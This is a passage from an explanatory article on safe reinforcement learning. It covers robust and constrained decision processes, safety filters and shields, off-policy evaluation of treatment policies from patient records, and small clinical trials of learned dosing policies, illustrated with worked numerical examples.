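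No simulator can supply patients or harvests on request. *ORVIT* (2025) obtains comparable guarantees for χ² and relative-entropy sets when the program learns by trial in the nominal environment. This removes the need for a simulator but reintroduces the dangers of exploration. For fixed records and relative-entropy sets, one earlier bound that *ORVIT* cites contains the factor e^H, where H is the number of steps, and this factor is about 485 million for 20 steps. The true requirement may be far lower, but a guarantee this loose is of no use to a hospital.

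### Continuous states and neural networks

The results so far mostly assume a finite number of states, but blood pressure, soil moisture and the angle of a robot's knee vary continuously. A program cannot store a separate ambiguity set for each of infinitely many states. It has to approximate the values, and the approximation can prevent the robust calculation from converging. One earlier method guaranteed convergence only if each outcome's probability under every plausible model was at most 1/γ times its probability under the nominal model. With γ = 0.9, that allows an increase of about 11%. Treatment A's failure rate might be 12% instead of 10%, which is a 20% increase, so the guarantee would not apply even there.

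Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, avoid this condition by building the set from a short list of simulators. Their examples include a company that orders stock without knowing whether demand will be low, normal or at its peak, and a drone flying in changing wind. In each state, the worst case can be any mixture of the simulators. The number of samples needed grows as 1/η², where η is the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. No method could improve on that rate, even for ordinary problems. The memory required does not depend on the number of states. The guarantee holds only up to the error in approximating the values, and it does not cover wind that no mixture of the simulators can reproduce.

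*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) starts from recorded disturbances, such as past demand, instead of a list of simulators. With enough records, the robust policy comes as close as desired to the best possible policy from every starting state. The predicted cost is also, with high confidence, an upper limit on the user's expected cost. A farmer or hospital manager could use such a limit directly, as long as future disturbances follow the same pattern as past ones.

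Neural networks make the inner minimisation unreliable, because the search may miss the worst model. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that some methods designed for robustness performed worse in their worst cases than ordinary training did. A policy trained against a single supposed worst case can do well there but remain weak elsewhere. The paper's method keeps several candidates for the worst simulator settings, trains against whichever is currently most harmful, and replaces candidates that become too similar or are seldom the worst. In 19 simulated robot tasks, its worst-case performance matched or exceeded that of the methods it was compared with. The search covers only the settings that engineers have chosen to vary, so it misses a joint that wears in a way nobody included in the simulator.

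## Setting limits on what a learned policy may do

The robust objective still combines harm and benefit into a single number, so a large enough benefit can outweigh an injury even in the worst case. Engineers who want to rule out an injury or an overdose need a limit that applies no matter how much reward the policy would earn by breaking it.

### Why a large penalty is weak protection

The simplest approach is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1,000 points for injuring someone and gains 2 points per trip by driving faster. If driving faster adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, the expected penalty rises by 1 point per trip, so the policy with the highest expected return drives faster. If the simulator underestimates the chance of injury by a factor of ten, the expected penalty in simulation rises by only 0.1 points. A penalty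 of a million points would stop the speeding, but the robot might never leave its dock, since every trip carries some risk.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a penalty sets how much performance is worth giving up to reduce harm, but doesn't set the level of harm. Finding a penalty that gives the desired level takes trial and error. In their example, a neural network had to do without at least half of its connections, and finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while anyone can see when a stated limit has been relaxed.

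Sometimes no penalty produces the desired policy. Take three invented policies for the robot:

| Policy | Reward per 1,000 hours | Near-collisions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 0 |
| Medium | 65 | 2 |
| Fast | 100 | 10 |

If the operator accepts two near-collisions, the medium policy is the best of the three. But no penalty per near-collision makes it win, because the fast policy scores highest when the penalty is below 4 points and the slow policy scores highest when it is above 4.

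### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm separate from reward. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, where "cost" means harm, not money. The designer sets a budget B for the expected total cost:

maximise over π: E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

subject to: E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ B

The usual way to solve this is to turn it into a problem without a constraint, its *Lagrangian* form:

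minimise over λ ≥ 0: maximise over π: { E(return) − λ × (E(total cost) − B) }

The multiplier λ works like a penalty, except that the program adjusts it during training. After each round, the program measures the policy's cost and updates λ with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − B))

When the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the policy stays below its budget, λ falls.

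For the delivery robot, let the budget B be 2 near-collisions, η be 0.15 and λ start at zero. The fast policy exceeds the budget by 8, so λ rises by 1.2 per round and reaches 4.8 after four rounds. The slow policy then scores highest. Because this policy is 2 under budget, λ falls by 0.3 per round until it reaches 3.9, when the fast policy scores highest again. From then on, the program alternates between one fast round and four slow ones.

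The average is exactly 2 near-collisions per 1,000 hours, and the average reward is 68, higher than the medium policy's 65. A robot that chose the fast policy at random for one shift in five would get the same averages. Such mixtures are often optimal in constrained problems, but anyone working beside this robot on a fast shift faces five times the permitted risk.

### What a limit on average cost still permits

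Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, trained simulated robots for runs of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 100 unsafe steps per run on average. A policy could meet that limit by being unsafe for 100 steps in every run, or by being unsafe at every step in one run out of ten and never otherwise. Because every unsafe step counts the same, the limit also does not distinguish a slight breach from a severe one.

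Cost can instead be defined as 1 when a run first becomes unsafe and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe, so setting the limit B to 0.01 allows at most 1% of runs to become unsafe. Setting B to zero allows none, but often no useful policy can meet that limit.

To limit severity as well, designers can constrain the CVaR of the total cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method meant to do this. The method includes the accumulated cost in the state. Once a run exceeds its budget, the method subtracts a multiple of that whole cost from the reward in a single step. The neural network then has to learn values that change abruptly at the budget.

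### Limits that must hold under every plausible model

A policy can meet its limit in the nominal model and break it in reality. Suppose the medium policy causes 2 near-collisions on dry floors but 5 on wet ones. If the floors may turn out to be wet, it should not qualify. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, therefore require the limit to hold for every model in the ambiguity set:

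maximise over π: minimum over P in the set: E(return)

subject to: maximum over P in the set: E(total cost) ≤ B

They also solve this with a multiplier, λ, but the model with the lowest return may not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose the cost is pesticide runoff, with a limit of 2 kg, and a spraying policy earns $2,000 with no runoff in a dry climate and $5,000 with 3 kg of runoff in a wet one. When λ is zero, the program treats the dry climate as the worst case because the policy earns less there. The policy produces no runoff in that climate, so λ stays at zero and the program accepts a policy that breaks the limit in a wet climate.

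Russel and colleagues' equations contain separate worst cases for performance and for the constraint, but their algorithm simulates only one, so the designer has to decide which has priority. In their test, a stock-management problem, the robust constrained policy earned more on average than a robust policy without constraints. They compared only returns, so the test doesn't show how well the constrained policy stayed within its limit.

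*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) explains that this mismatch invalidates the standard theory behind the multiplier. One alternative, from *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), has a guarantee but must search over target values of the objective, solving an inner problem for each one it tries. But according to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), this search needs very many samples and can fail when the estimates are noisy.

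Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from a policy's score when it breaks its limit, equal to a large multiple of the excess. A policy that stays within the limit loses nothing. In the spraying example, with profits in thousands of dollars and a multiple of 10, the wet climate scores 5 − 10 × (3 − 2) = −5. This makes the wet climate the worst case, so the program detects the runoff. *CSPO* (2026) warns that such large penalties can make training noisier and policies too cautious.

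Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average violation per training run shrinks towards zero, without letting safe runs cancel out unsafe ones. Their proof assumes that the system responds smoothly to small changes and that the program's estimates of its own model error are reliable. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps in a run. Because violations disappear only over many runs, the proof offers little protection to the first patients.

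Robust constraints have made a large difference in simulation. Queeney and colleagues' method takes each recorded transition and shifts the next state in the direction that most lowers the return or raises the cost, by about 2% on average. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a risk measure to a range of such shifts instead. Both papers trained policies on five simulated robot tasks and tested them after changing the physical conditions:

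| Training method | Tests within the limit | Reward, relative to ordinary constraint | Cost, relative to ordinary constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robust constraint | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Risk measure over models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Simulator varied in the property that later changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Simulator varied in a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

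Varying the simulator helped little when the researchers varied the wrong property. The robust constraint did not require them to guess which property would change, but it still failed in 13% of tests. Its guarantee covers only models inside the ambiguity set, and the test conditions could fall outside that set. Both papers also acknowledge that limiting expected cost is a different kind of safety from keeping a system out of dangerous states altogether.

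### A filter that knows how far the robot needs to stop

A constraint affects how a policy learns but does not check the actions the policy later takes. A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each action before the machine carries it out. The rule that cut off an overloaded motor in the physical Atari experiment was a very simple safety filter.

Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its brakes respond after a delay of 100 milliseconds, or 0.1 seconds. The distance it needs is

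stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

which is 1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. The robot is now 0.45 m from the person:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as continuing at 1 m/s for another tenth of a second.
2. The filter predicts the result. The robot would be 0.35 m from the person, still moving at 1 m/s.
3. The filter checks whether the robot could still stop from there. It could, just barely, so the filter passes the action on.
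4. A tenth of a second later, the policy proposes the same action again. This time the robot would end up only 0.25 m away and could no longer stop in time. The filter rejects the action, and the *fallback controller*, a simple trusted rule, applies the brakes.

The filter checks whether the next position is safe and whether the fallback controller could still prevent harm from there. Without the second check, the filter would let the robot continue until it was a few centimetres from the person, too close for any action to prevent a collision.

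The calculation depends on the braking figure. If a slippery floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 m to stop. The filter, working as designed, still uses 0.35 m, so the robot brakes too late and hits the person at about 0.7 m/s.

A robust filter would use the worst plausible braking figure and require 0.6 m. This would slow the robot on dry floors too. At 0.35 m from a person, its top speed would be 0.74 m/s, down from 1 m/s under the original filter. A sensor that detects slippery floors could let the robot move somewhat faster on dry ones, but the filter would then depend on the sensor.

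### Barrier functions and shields

A *control barrier function* makes the filter's intervention more gradual. It gives each state a number h, the safety margin, which must not fall below zero. For the robot, h could be the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. At every step, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(present state)

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.2, a margin of 1 m can shrink to 0.8 m in one step and to 0.64 m in the next, but it never reaches zero. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter usually picks the one closest to the policy's proposal, so the robot slows down smoothly instead of braking hard at the last moment. The difficult part is finding a function for which a permitted action always exists. The function also inherits errors in the model. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, the robot's calculated margin is 0.15 m, but on the slippery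 floor the true margin is −0.1 m.

A *shield* restricts the policy to actions that satisfy a formal safety rule, and a computer can work it out in advance from a model. Most earlier shields needed the exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one from an ambiguity set instead. For every state, the computer first finds β(s), the lowest probability of ever breaking the rule that a policy can guarantee under the least favourable model. If s already breaks the rule, β(s) is 1. Otherwise:

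β(s) = min over a of { max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × β(s′) }

The operator then sets a *violation budget*, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule during the whole run. At each step, the shield assigns part of this risk to each possible next state. No state may receive less than its β, and the worst-case average of these assigned risks must not exceed the remaining budget.

Suppose the remaining risk budget is 5%. An action has an estimated probability of 0.1 of leading to a crowded corridor, where the risk β is 20%. Otherwise it leads to an empty one, where β is 2%. The average risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, so a shield that uses this estimate allows the action. If the data are consistent with a probability as high as 0.2, the worst-case average is 5.6%, which is over the budget. The robust shield then lets the policy take the action only some of the time and a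 safer one the rest of the time. If the policy's proposal doesn't fit the budget, the program uses a safe choice that it computed beforehand.

The researchers tested this on two versions each of a video-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a small Pacman game. They drew between 10 and 20,000 sample transitions for each state and action, and built ambiguity sets that contained the true model with 95% confidence. They kept the Pacman shield to 4,624 states by leaving out the coins, which do not affect safety but can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways.

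The robust shields stayed within the permitted risk. Shields based on single estimates often exceeded it when there were few samples, though their policies frequently earned high rewards. With little data, the robust policies earned lower rewards, and for one version of Pacman the researchers could not build a robust shield. With more data, performance approached that of a shield with the exact model.

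Four of the six tasks allowed a violation probability of up to 50%, which is far too high for a hospital. The strictest allowed 1%. Each trained policy had only 15 test runs, and a policy that broke the rule in 10% of runs would have about a one in five chance of passing all 15. The evidence for low risks therefore comes mainly from the proof.

The proof assumes that the states capture everything relevant to safety and that the samples come from the system the policy will run on. Samples alone cannot show that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. The samples in the experiments came from a simulator. Collecting them on a real robot would require trying every dangerous action repeatedly.

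### Blending a safe controller with a learned one

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, mix the actions of a safe controller and a learned policy:

action = w × safe action + (1 − w) × learned action

The safe controller uses an estimated model to plan several steps ahead within fixed limits, and it replans after every action. The weight w starts close to 1 in every state, so the safe controller largely determines the program's actions at first. As the program gains experience in a state, w can fall there if the learned policy is expected to produce a higher return.

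The researchers counted failures in the first 100 training runs of four simulated tasks and averaged them over five repetitions:

| Method | Blood glucose, insulin only | Blood glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary learning | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Learning with a cost constraint | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |

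The constrained learner failed so often because it had to fail before it could learn to avoid failure. The safe controller never failed but also never improved, and the blended controller eventually achieved clearly higher returns than the safe one.

To imitate unusual patients, Tian and colleagues changed two parameters of the insulin-only task that determine how quickly insulin and its effects fade. They report that the method remained safe with mismatches of more than 60% between the estimated and true parameters. Failures began when both parameters were at or below 37.5% of their assumed values, a mismatch of 62.5%. The safe controller caused all of these failures because its model was misleading. Tian and colleagues list a reasonably accurate model as an assumption of the method.

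Blending also lacks a filter's final check, so once w has fallen, nothing prevents the learned policy from taking an unsafe action. Even a mixture of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers to the left of a person and the other to the right, an equal blend drives straight toward the person.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The main objection to safety filters is that they guard only against hazards that someone has included in the model. The stopping-distance filter assumes that the person stands still. On the dry floor, a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m during the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop. The robot would therefore need 1.25 m instead of 0.35 m, or 2.25 m on the slippery floor. A designer can add walking people to the model, but might not include a child who runs or a box that slides off the robot when it brakes. Similarly, a cap on each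 pesticide dose does not protect the fish downstream if many permitted doses add up.

Broad limits offer some protection against hazards nobody foresaw. Limited to 0.3 m/s, the robot stops within 8 cm even on the slippery floor and does less damage to anything it hits, but each trip takes more than three times as long. Testing before release can also reveal unforeseen hazards, if the tests include them.

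A filter also needs a safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a robot lifting a patient out of bed cannot safely stop halfway. An insulin pump that stops may let the patient's blood glucose rise to a dangerous level, and a farmer who stops spraying may lose the crop. For insulin and spraying, the best available fallback is often the usual treatment or spraying plan, which sometimes fails too.

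## Judging a treatment policy from past patient records

A safety filter can block a dangerous dose, but a doctor also needs to know whether the policy proposing the doses is better than current practice. Outside a formal trial, a doctor cannot test the policy directly by giving patients a doubtful treatment just to learn what it does. A trial can compare only a few policies, while a learning program may produce thousands.

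Researchers train treatment policies offline, on records of what doctors did, and usually test them on such records as well. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. In 45 of them, the only test was on historical data.

Judging a treatment policy from past records is hard because the records show only how patients fared under their doctors' choices. *Off-policy evaluation* is the attempt to estimate how the same patients would have fared under the policy.

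### Three estimators and what they assume

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have:

value of the policy ≈ (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × Gᵢ

wᵢ = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients and Gᵢ is the return of patient i. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action in the recorded state, and b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the doctors would choose it.

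Suppose doctors gave a drug to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 160 of those 200 recovered. The new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, each untreated patient has a weight of 0, and the estimated recovery rate is 5 × 160/1,000 = 80%.

Importance sampling is right on average under three assumptions. The doctors must sometimes have chosen each action that the policy would choose. The researchers must know how likely the doctors were to choose each action, which in practice they estimate from the same records. And the records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

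*Fitted Q-evaluation* needs no weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, a neural network adjusts its estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with recorded next states in place of transition probabilities. After many rounds, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q over the patients' first states, using the policy's own action in each. The method uses every record, including those where the doctor's treatment was quite different from the policy's. But it assumes that the network predicts well even for actions the doctors seldom took, and that the recorded state includes everything relevant from the patient's history. Like importance sampling, it also assumes that doctors had no unrecorded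 reasons for their choices.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a formula that amounts to

value of the policy ≈ average of { R̂(s, π(s)) + w × (r − R̂(s, a)) }

where R̂ is the predicted reward. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea to sequences of decisions.

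In the example, suppose that the true recovery rate with the drug is 80%. The researchers might wrongly predict 70%, or they might wrongly believe that doctors treat 25% of such patients, which would make the weight 4 instead of 5:

| Error | Importance sampling | Prediction alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction only | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong weights only | 64% | 80% | 80% |
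| Both wrong | 64% | 70% | 78% |

The estimate is accurate as long as one of its two parts is, as *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) states for a related method. This protects against an error in either part, but not against a gap in the records that makes both inaccurate.

### Few doctors do what the policy would have done

A policy that makes a decision every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions. Suppose it recommends exactly one action at each step, and the doctor independently picks that action with some fixed probability. Any record in which the doctor picks a different action even once gets a weight of zero.

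| Chance that the doctor picks the policy's action | Records that match throughout | Expected matches among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | about 4,000 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 180 |
| 50% | about 4 in a million | 0.04 |

If doctors agreed with the policy on 50% of decisions, a hospital would need the records of about 262,000 patients to expect one whose treatment matched the policy throughout. With 80% agreement, about 180 of 10,000 patients would match. If 10% of those 180 died, the margin of error on the death rate would be about 4.4 percentage points, so the hospital could not tell from the records whether the policy had cut deaths from 10% to 8%. The policies that could improve care most are often the hardest to test because they differ most from what doctors already do.

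A policy that sometimes varies its choices rules out fewer records, but the weights can then be wildly unequal. Researchers measure the damage with the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10, but if one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an evaluation of a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots, using data from a stroke registry. The evaluation included 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of that number. A common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about 980 trillion.

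Several techniques limit the effect of extreme weights. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which introduces some bias but, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), lowers the variance. Researchers can also cap the weights, as the stroke study did at 10, but the capped estimate then describes a slightly different policy. Doubly robust estimators still contain the weights, so they too depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tried four importance-sampling methods, two of them doubly robust, on sepsis patients' records and considered all four unreliable there.

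Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights, but it has to extrapolate wherever doctors never took the policy's action.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Doctors notice signs that are never recorded, such as how pale a patient looks or how hard it is for the patient to finish a sentence. If those signs lead doctors to prescribe a stronger drug, the drug will appear in the records alongside bad outcomes that it did not cause, a problem called *hidden confounding*.

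Take 2,000 invented patients whose records look identical. Half are in fact severely ill, which the doctors can see at the bedside but do not record:

| | Given the strong drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All, as recorded | 900 | 575 (64%) | 1,100 | 910 (83%) |

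The drug helps both groups. If everyone received it, 77.5% of patients would recover, compared with 70% if nobody did. But a researcher who sees only the last row would conclude that withholding the drug raises recovery from 64% to 83%.

All three estimators give the same wrong answer of 83% for a policy of never using the drug. Doctors made each choice about half the time, so overlap is not the problem, and more patients would only make the wrong figure more precise. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check, and researchers must still examine the assumptions the estimators share. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation at first differed by 0.055, above the tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference was 0.007.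 This is reassuring about the calculation, but the two methods would also agree if the registry lacked an important factor.

Researchers cannot measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. One standard method uses a number Γ (capital gamma), the largest factor by which hidden reasons could have multiplied or divided the odds that a doctor chose a given action. If a patient's weight according to the records is w, the true weight then lies between

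1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ × (w − 1)

To find the lowest possible value of the policy, the researcher gives the patients who recovered the smallest weights in this range and those who did not the largest, then divides by the total weight. Reversing the choice gives the highest value. For the 2,000 patients, the bounds on the recovery rate are:

| Γ | Nobody gets the drug | Everybody gets it |
|---|---|---|
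| 1 (no hidden reasons) | 83% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 77–87% | 53–73% |
| 2 | 72–90% | 45–79% |
| 7.4 | 43–97% | 17–94% |

The ranges begin to overlap when Γ is about 1.65, and above that the records no longer show which policy is better. In this example the doctors' hidden reasons correspond to a Γ of 7.4, because the odds of going without the drug were 9 to 1 for a mildly ill patient but only about 1.2 to 1 overall. The bounds for 7.4 contain the true recovery rates but are too wide to show which policy is better.

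The method resembles the ambiguity sets described earlier, with the doctors' unknown reasons in place of unknown transition probabilities, and it has the same weakness that somebody has to choose the set's size. One way to choose is to hide a recorded factor, such as blood pressure, and calculate how much the odds change without it. Long treatments make the bounds much looser. If a treatment involves 18 decisions and doctors pick the policy's action 80% of the time, even a Γ of 1.5 allows a large difference between two patients whose records are identical and match the policy at every decision. Their true weights could differ by a factor of 19.

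### Algorithms that stay near the doctors' choices

A program that picks actions with the highest estimated value tends to choose ones with little data behind them, as in the earlier example of the barely tried pesticide. Conservative algorithms discourage such actions.

*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. For a single decision, the simplest version reduces each estimate by

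α × (μ/b − 1)

Here b is how often doctors chose the action in that state, μ is how often the program would currently choose it, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose doctors gave a standard dose 95% of the time and a high dose 5% of the time, and the program would choose each half the time. The values estimated from the records are 60 for the standard dose and 66 for the high one. With α at 1, the high dose loses 0.5/0.05 − 1 = 9 points and drops to 57, while the standard dose gains about half a point. The program therefore stays with the standard dose, and patients miss out on the benefit if the high dose really is better.

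*Implicit Q-learning* estimates what the better recorded actions achieved in each kind of situation, then trains a policy to imitate those actions more closely than the rest. It never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the records. *Behavioural cloning* is simpler and copies all the doctors' decisions, including the bad ones.

None of these algorithms can correct for confounding. Doctors gave the drug to 45% of the 2,000 patients above, so neither giving nor withholding it is rare. With α at 1, conservative Q-learning would change each of the two recovery estimates by about a tenth of a percentage point and would still recommend withholding a drug that saves lives. Zhao makes the general point that conservative algorithms reduce extrapolation beyond the data but can't recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

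Nor do they guarantee enough overlap for a reliable test. The stroke policy with an effective sample of 94 patients came from conservative Q-learning.

### A simulated trial of insulin dosing

Even a complete record can mislead if researchers convert it to fixed time steps. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but the standard algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. In 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had converted the records this way, often by averaging everything within each interval. Sepsis studies commonly use four-hour intervals.

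Frost and colleagues first examined how this affects real records, using data from 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. When staff raised the insulin rate after a high blood glucose reading, they typically did so 14 minutes later, so the reading and the rate change tend to fall in the same interval. To keep a program from using future information, researchers usually pair each interval's actions with the previous interval's measurements, which can reverse cause and effect.

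Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 9:20 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:34. If the record groups everything from 8:00 to 12:00 into one interval, the nurse appears to be responding to the normal glucose readings from before 8:00, and the jump looks like a result of the extra insulin. Frost and colleagues found such reversals of cause and effect in more than 70% of the paired events, and wider intervals produced more of them. Averaging also hides emergencies, since a dangerously low reading of 3 mmol/L and a high one of 11 average to a healthy 7.

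They then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Each run lasted 48 hours unless the patient's glucose reached an extreme level, which ended the run with a large penalty.

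Frost and colleagues needed a competent but imperfect doctor to generate the records. They trained a policy inside the simulator and stopped at about 70–80% of its best performance. It set the insulin rate at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours, and the team recorded ten million time steps. They prepared these records in several ways and trained behavioural cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on each version, with 50 training runs per combination. Finally, they let the resulting policies treat the six test patients:

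| Version of the records | Results compared with the simulated doctor | Retrospective estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, with the real decision times | Both Q-learning methods did substantially better | Fairly accurate |
| Every ten minutes treated as a new decision | Only implicit Q-learning did better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Grouped into two-hour intervals | No method did better | Far too high |
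| Grouped into four-hour intervals | Every method did worse | Far too high |

Policies trained on the four-hour records scored up to 60% lower than those trained on intact ones. Yet fitted Q-evaluation, applied to grouped records, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital that relied on that estimate could have started a human trial of a policy that performed worse than its own doctors.

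The estimate failed because it used the same distorted records as the training, including their false patterns. Frost and colleagues also used intact records and let the time between decisions vary in the learning equation, discounting the next value by γ once for every ten minutes that had passed. With this method, the retrospective estimates were close to the truth.

The size of the effect may differ in a hospital. The simulated doctor's timing was random, but a real doctor returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Four-hour intervals were also a severe test, because the simulated doctor made a decision about every 65 minutes on average, so each interval combined three or four decisions. In other respects the simulation was easier than real life. The simulated doctor chose doses from the same kinds of observations that the learning programs received, so no unrecorded bedside impressions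 confounded the records, and few hospitals have ten million time steps of data on one treatment. Good calibration under those conditions does not show that fitted Q-evaluation would be accurate on ordinary hospital records.

### The three policies that reached patients

Of the five studies in the review that went beyond retrospective tests, two used simulated patients and three involved people.

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested policies on four Parkinson's patients who had electrodes in their brains to relieve symptoms. Ordinary devices stimulate at a constant strength, but the learned policies adjusted it every two seconds, between zero and the level clinicians had set for that patient. Between monthly visits, the researchers retrained the policies on all the data collected so far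 and used a learned model of the patient to estimate which ones were worth testing next.

The policies used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation, and most comparisons of symptoms showed no significant difference. But with only four patients and sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Experimenting was also unusually safe in this setting, because staff supervised every session and the effects of weak stimulation showed quickly. The researchers could therefore collect early data with random stimulation levels above a safe minimum, which they could not have done with chemotherapy.

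In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 men an app that adjusted their pelvic-floor exercises after prostate surgery. Over three months, the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. The study had no control group, and since this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months, some of the men would probably have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

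A wrong action posed the most immediate danger in the trial of insulin for type 2 diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a model of how patients respond to insulin, then used that model to train a dosing policy. A second part of the training objective kept the doses close to those doctors had given.

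Sixteen patients at a hospital in Shanghai received doses from the policy for up to five days. The patients did not know whether the policy or a doctor had chosen their doses, but all of them received the policy's recommendations, so again there was no control group. Doctors checked the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them.

Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share of time below it barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose low enough to need another person's help or below 2.2 mmol/L, and none had high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids.

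These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the policy was better than a doctor. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin themselves would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall they then observed in the trial. The safety evidence is also limited, because even if the true risk of a severe episode were 17% per patient, there would be about a 5% chance of no severe episodes among 16 patients. Because doctors could overrule the program, the trial tested the program and the doctors together.

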